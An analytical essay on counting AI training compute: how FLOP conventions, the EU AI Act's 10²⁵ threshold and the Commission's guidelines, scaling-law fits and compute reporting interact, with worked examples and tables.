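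The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

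US thresholds are ten times higher. A 2023 federal order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses the same figure to define a frontier model and counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

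Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 23.3 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two gives 0.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, so the developer would not have to do any of the extra work under the AI Act.

### What the European Commission counts

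The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate the figure. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If the developer merges existing models or builds on one, the compute used to train them counts too. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format.

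Developers can leave out compute used for evaluations, failed data experiments and research that only taught their engineers something. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and of larger "parent" models whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Recomputation of intermediate results to save memory doesn't count either.

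The annex on training compute doesn't define a multiply-add, but both of its methods count one as two operations. The first method is the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, and the second uses chip makers' published peak speeds. The next table applies the guidelines to four invented models, each above or below the threshold depending on the counting convention. Figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Choice | Lower count | Higher count | Under the guidelines |
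|---|---|---|---|
| Count a multiply-add as one operation or two | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Leave out or include post-training as large as pretraining | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Leave out or include full recomputation | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| Leave out or include the writing of all training text by a model ten times larger | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7, or 0.4 if the text is public |

The last row shows a weakness in the guidelines. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But a developer that generated the text itself knows how much compute it used, and could reduce the official count more than fourfold by publishing the text, without changing the model.

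Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, and they report it to two significant figures. An estimate of 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP allows for a true value between 0.49 and 0.91 × 10²⁵. A developer that miscounts multiply-adds could report that estimate when the true value is 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is far outside the range. Epoch AI's best grade allows an error of a factor of three. The Commission can require more accuracy because developers know details that outsiders have to guess.

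Even with a 30 percent margin of error, the true value could be on either side of the threshold if the estimate is between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers have to make the estimate before the main training run begins. If it is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they only have to keep monitoring their compute.

Utilization alone can use up the margin. For one of its examples, an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, the European Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 50 percent:

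200,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

This estimate is just above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model that can generate text, speech, images or video to be general-purpose. At 30 percent utilization, the estimate would be 6.5 × 10²², below that threshold. It reaches the threshold at 46 percent, which is within Epoch AI's typical range for large runs, so a developer near the threshold needs to measure utilization rather than assume it.

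A footnote in the guidelines also misstates when the 6 × parameters × tokens formula is safe to use, so a developer could follow the footnote and still miss the required accuracy. It allows the formula for models whose number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Nearly every language model passes that test, and a model with a billion parameters would pass it even with inputs of a million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the guidelines cite, compared the length of the text with the model's width, which is far smaller than its number of parameters. For a width of 8,192, attention adds more than 30 percent to the formula's result once training texts exceed about 20,000 tokens, or about 39,000 if the count leaves out masked comparisons.

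Like the counting rules, the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models. It raised this tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not representative. The 10²⁵ threshold may also change. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. However, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models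 were about to pass the threshold.

Once a threshold is in force, developers whose models are near it need to know exactly what to count, even though a tenfold change in the threshold would affect far more models than a twofold counting error.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim wrote in 2021 that the ambiguity over multiply-adds hardly matters for the trend, and he has since made a similar argument about regulation. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They recommend counting operations from the model's design, but say the exact details are "not critical" because compute for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year.

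Their main claim is that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outside parties such as cloud companies could check it. Developers can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, since that usually makes the model less capable. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. Measuring capabilities or estimating risks directly would be more informative, but that is harder and often impossible before the model exists.

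Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they don't want it alone to determine what safety measures a developer must take. They think a model above the threshold should go through evaluations and risk assessments, and that the results should determine the measures.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is much more sceptical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she objects that laws set thresholds in FLOP without specifying how to measure it, which leaves loopholes. She also argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for any fixed threshold to work. Better data and training methods make small models more capable, and some models improve by using more compute after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵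 or 10²⁶ over some other figure.

The Commission's guidelines, published a year after Hooker's essay, answer much of her objection about measurement. They settle most of the choices that can change a count by a factor of two, although some loopholes remain, such as the treatment of public synthetic data. The lack of independent verification is a more serious gap. Ansari finds that the EU and US rules both rely on figures developers report themselves, and that neither government has an independent technical way to check them. Outside parties could in principle verify compute, as Heim and Koessler argue, but this is not yet part of the system.

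More precise counting wouldn't resolve Hooker's objection about risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which performs worse than the far smaller Llama 3 8B. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but took only five times as much compute, because its developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama took 7 × 10²³. Llama still performs better with less compute, and no counting convention would reverse that.

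Heim and Koessler can reply that a first filter only has to select most of the models worth examining, even if it ranks some incorrectly, and that the later assessment can correct its errors. How well this works under the AI Act depends on the direction of the error.

If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer can present benchmark results and other evidence that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the obligations apply until the European Commission accepts the argument. A developer whose compute is overcounted therefore loses time and money, but the Commission can still lift the obligations.

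If an undercount puts a dangerous model below the threshold, the developer won't notify the Commission, and nobody is obliged to examine the model. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but it first has to learn that the model deserves attention. Developers could make this less common by notifying the Commission whenever the upper end of their estimated range passes 10²⁵ FLOP. With a 30 percent margin of error, they would report any model with an estimate above about 0.77 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

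Fast growth limits the effect of undercounting in some cases. If a developer quadruples its training compute each year but undercounts it by half, its reported compute will pass the threshold only six months late. This supports Heim and Koessler's remark about exact details, as long as the aim is to identify companies at the frontier. The error matters more when a developer keeps making models of about the same size. If its true compute stays at 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it reports half of that, its reported compute will stay below the threshold indefinitely.

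Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it, and 14 percent in the largest typical case they knew of. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. By the estimates they cite, post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, so even a count that includes post-training compute can greatly understate its effect.

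Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set each year at a percentile of the models released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An error that halves every compute figure would not change which models exceed a percentile threshold, because their ranking would stay the same. But developers can compare a planned training run with a fixed number, whereas they could not be sure beforehand where their model would rank among the year's releases.

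### Scaling laws and model size

Developers also use compute figures to decide how large a model should be. With a given budget, they can train a large model on a small amount of text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues tried to find the best balance in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues did so again in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Both teams trained many models of different sizes, looked for the size that gave the lowest prediction error at each level of compute, and fitted a power law:

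best number of parameters ∝ compute^a

Kaplan and colleagues found that the exponent a was 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.50, which means that parameters and training tokens should grow equally fast. The next table shows how much their advice differs.

| Increase in compute | Parameters, a = 0.73 | Tokens, a = 0.73 | Parameters and tokens, a = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 5.4x | 1.9x | 3.2x each |
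| 100x | 29x | 3.5x | 10x each |
| 1,000x | 155x | 6.5x | 32x each |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary matrices, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The omission mattered because many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were so small that these matrices made up a large share of their parameters.

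An invented example shows how this raises the exponent. Suppose a small model has 20 million parameters in its layers and 40 million in its vocabulary matrices. A larger model is four times as wide and has four times as many layers. Its layers contain 64 times as many parameters (1,280 million), but its vocabulary matrices contain only four times as many (160 million). The total rises 24-fold, from 60 million to 1,440 million. If the training text also grows 24-fold, as Hoffmann and colleagues would advise, compute grows 24 × 24 = 576-fold and the exponent is 0.50.

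Without the vocabulary matrices, the same two models appear to differ by a factor of 64 in parameters and 64 × 24 = 1,536 in compute. The exponent becomes log 64 / log 1,536, or 0.57.

Leaving out the vocabulary also changes which small models look best. Adding layers to a small model raises the counted compute a lot but the total number of parameters only a little. At low budgets, the models that look best are therefore even smaller and trained on more text. The omission makes almost no difference at high budgets, so the fitted line becomes even steeper. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann and colleagues' results with the 2020 counting rule and similarly small models, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

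This distortion is like the one a drifting error causes in the growth trend, except that the error changes with model size instead of time. A constant error, such as counting every multiply-add as one operation, would not change the exponent, but it could still mislead a developer who uses someone else's scaling law. If the law counts a multiply-add as one operation and the developer's budget counts it as two, the developer will look up the model size for twice the correct amount of compute. With an exponent of 0.50, the recommended model will be 1.4 times as large as it should be.

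Differences in counting explain only part of the disagreement. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* found that the compute used by the final vocabulary step was one of three causes. The other two were that the initial period of slow learning was too long for the smaller 2020 models, and that the training settings needed adjusting for each model size. Pearce and Song relied mainly on simulation, which can show that a counting rule is enough to produce a steep exponent but can't rule out that training settings also contributed.

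### Two counts of the same experiment

Researchers still count training compute both with and without the vocabulary matrices. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (Utpala, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports results both ways. It studies models that run some of their layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. The paper's ordinary 170-million-parameter model takes 1,112 billion FLOP per training sequence with the vocabulary matrices and 638 billion without them.

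Whether the compute count includes the vocabulary also changes the measured overhead of looping. A looped training step takes 1.53 times as much compute as an ordinary one with the vocabulary included, and 1.92 times as much without it. The ratio rises because leaving out the vocabulary lowers the ordinary model's compute, while the repeated layers add the same amount under both rules.

Leaving the vocabulary out of the count multiplies the ordinary model's compute by 0.57 and the looped model's by 0.72. Utpala and colleagues write that changing the convention only rescales the compute axis of their charts, but these different factors also change the comparison between the models. Their main result is that looped models reach the same prediction error with up to 2.8 times less compute on one dataset and 3.3 times less on another. Without the vocabulary, these savings would shrink by about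 a fifth, to about 2.2–2.3 times and 2.6–2.7 times.

Neither figure matches the arithmetic the chips perform, because the inclusive count covers the input lookup and the other omits the final step. Counting the final step but not the lookup gives about 875 billion FLOP for the ordinary model, and the looped model uses 1.67 times as much.

Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026) had to recalculate their compute partway through *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, a study of more than 6,000 training runs of models that make predictions from tables of data. The software they first used to count operations left out the attention products, the multiplications that relate different parts of a table to each other.

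Attention products account for about 47 percent of the operations in the layers, according to Hog and colleagues' corrected formula, when the model has a width of 32 and the table has nine columns and 400 rows (half of them labelled). The share is about 11 percent for a model with a width of 64 and a table with 100 rows. Because the error depends on the size of the model and the table, it could have changed the fitted scaling laws as well as the totals.

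The correction also moved earlier measurements away from the compute levels at which Hog and colleagues had planned to compare models, so they set up a common series of levels. They kept a measurement if it was within 2.3 percent of a level. Otherwise, they estimated the value from the measurements on either side, provided those were close enough together.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two companies release models with the same benchmark scores. Company A reports 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Company B reports 2 × 10²⁴, so B claims its training is 1.5 times as efficient as A's. The table shows what happens to the claim if the companies counted differently.

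| Counting rules | A's compute by a common rule | B's compute by a common rule | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5x |
| Only B counted a multiply-add as one | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.75x |
| Only A counted a multiply-add as one | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3x |
| Only A included full recomputation | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x |

In the second row, B's model is actually less efficient than A's. A reader who doesn't know the counting rules can't tell whether B improved on A's methods.

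Outside estimates have the same problem even when they follow one convention. If each figure is accurate to within a factor of 3, Epoch AI's best grade, and the errors are independent, their ratio is accurate only to within a factor of about 4.7, so an apparent advantage of 1.5x has a 90 percent interval from 0.3x to 7x. To establish a 1.5x advantage at that confidence level, both estimates would have to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3. That is close to the accuracy the Commission asks of developers, but much greater than outsiders can usually achieve.

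Comparisons within one study are safer, because counting all the models in the same way cancels any constant error. But the error doesn't cancel when a counting convention leaves out more of one design's computation than another's, as with the looped models. The choice of convention then biases the comparison in favour of one design.

### Budgeting a training run

To budget a run, a developer turns the hardware formula around and calculates the chip time from the planned number of operations:

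chip time = training compute / (peak speed × utilization)

The required time is inversely proportional to utilization, so a run at 30 percent utilization takes 1.67 times as long as one at 50 percent. The table applies this to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100 chips, with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Utilization | Chip-hours | Days on 5,000 chips | Cost |
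|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.6 million | 47 | $11 million |
| 40 percent | 7.0 million | 59 | $14 million |
| 30 percent | 9.4 million | 78 | $19 million |

A developer that reserved the chips for 47 days would have to extend the reservation by a month or stop with 60 percent of the training done. For someone following the trend, the same difference in utilization equals only about four and a half months of growth.

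Mixing counting conventions can cause an even larger shortfall. If the developer counts each multiply-add as one operation but uses the manufacturer's peak speed, in which each one counts as two, the calculation gives 2.8 million chip-hours at 50 percent utilization instead of 5.6 million. Using either convention for both compute and speed would give the right answer.

The same applies to recomputation. If the 50 percent figure is hardware utilization from a run with full recomputation, only 37.5 percent of the peak speed goes towards the operations in the usual formula, and the run needs 7.5 million chip-hours. Developers can avoid most of these errors by timing a short trial on the same chips to measure how many tokens they process per second. Outsiders estimating the cost of a competitor's run usually don't have this measurement.

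### What a compute report should state

A single total is not enough for any of these uses, because readers can't convert it to another convention without knowing how the developer obtained it. The next table lists the details they need, with examples of how large their errors could be without them.

| Detail | Possible error if missing |
|---|---|
| Operations per multiply-add | 2x |
| Active and total parameters | 18x for DeepSeek-V3 |
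| Tokens processed, including repeated passes | 164x for one of the Commission's example models |
| Length of the training texts, and whether the count includes attention | 2x at a width of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens |
| Treatment of the vocabulary matrices | 1.7x for Utpala and colleagues' ordinary model |
| Treatment of recomputation | 1.3x |
| Compute for each stage of training | 2x if post-training equals pretraining |
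| Compute for writing synthetic data | 4.3x if a model ten times larger wrote all of it |
| Type of chip, chip-hours and number format | 2x if a reader assumes 16 bits instead of 8 |
| Utilization, and whether it includes recomputation | 1.7x between 30 and 50 percent |

The 164-fold error comes from a model trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 passes. An estimate based only on the size of the dataset would miss more than 99 percent of the training.

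The report should also give a range for the total and explain where the uncertainty comes from. The European Commission already requires part of this. Developers above the threshold must describe their method and any approximations, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions and the resulting uncertainty. The AI Act also allows the Commission to prescribe methods of calculation so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. But the Act requires the authorities to keep such documentation confidential, so better reports to the Commission would make the thresholds more reliable without necessarily giving researchers better data on the trend.

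A public report would be most useful if it gave the inputs for both methods of estimating compute. For the model with 100 billion parameters and 23.3 trillion tokens, the developer might report 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 7.9 million H100-hours, which implies a utilization of 50 percent. If the developer mistakenly reported half that total, the same hours would imply 25 percent, which is low but not impossible, since Epoch AI's guide gives the same figure for GPT-3. Readers could not detect the error from the chip-hours alone, but they could from the parameters and tokens, because six times their product would be twice the reported total.
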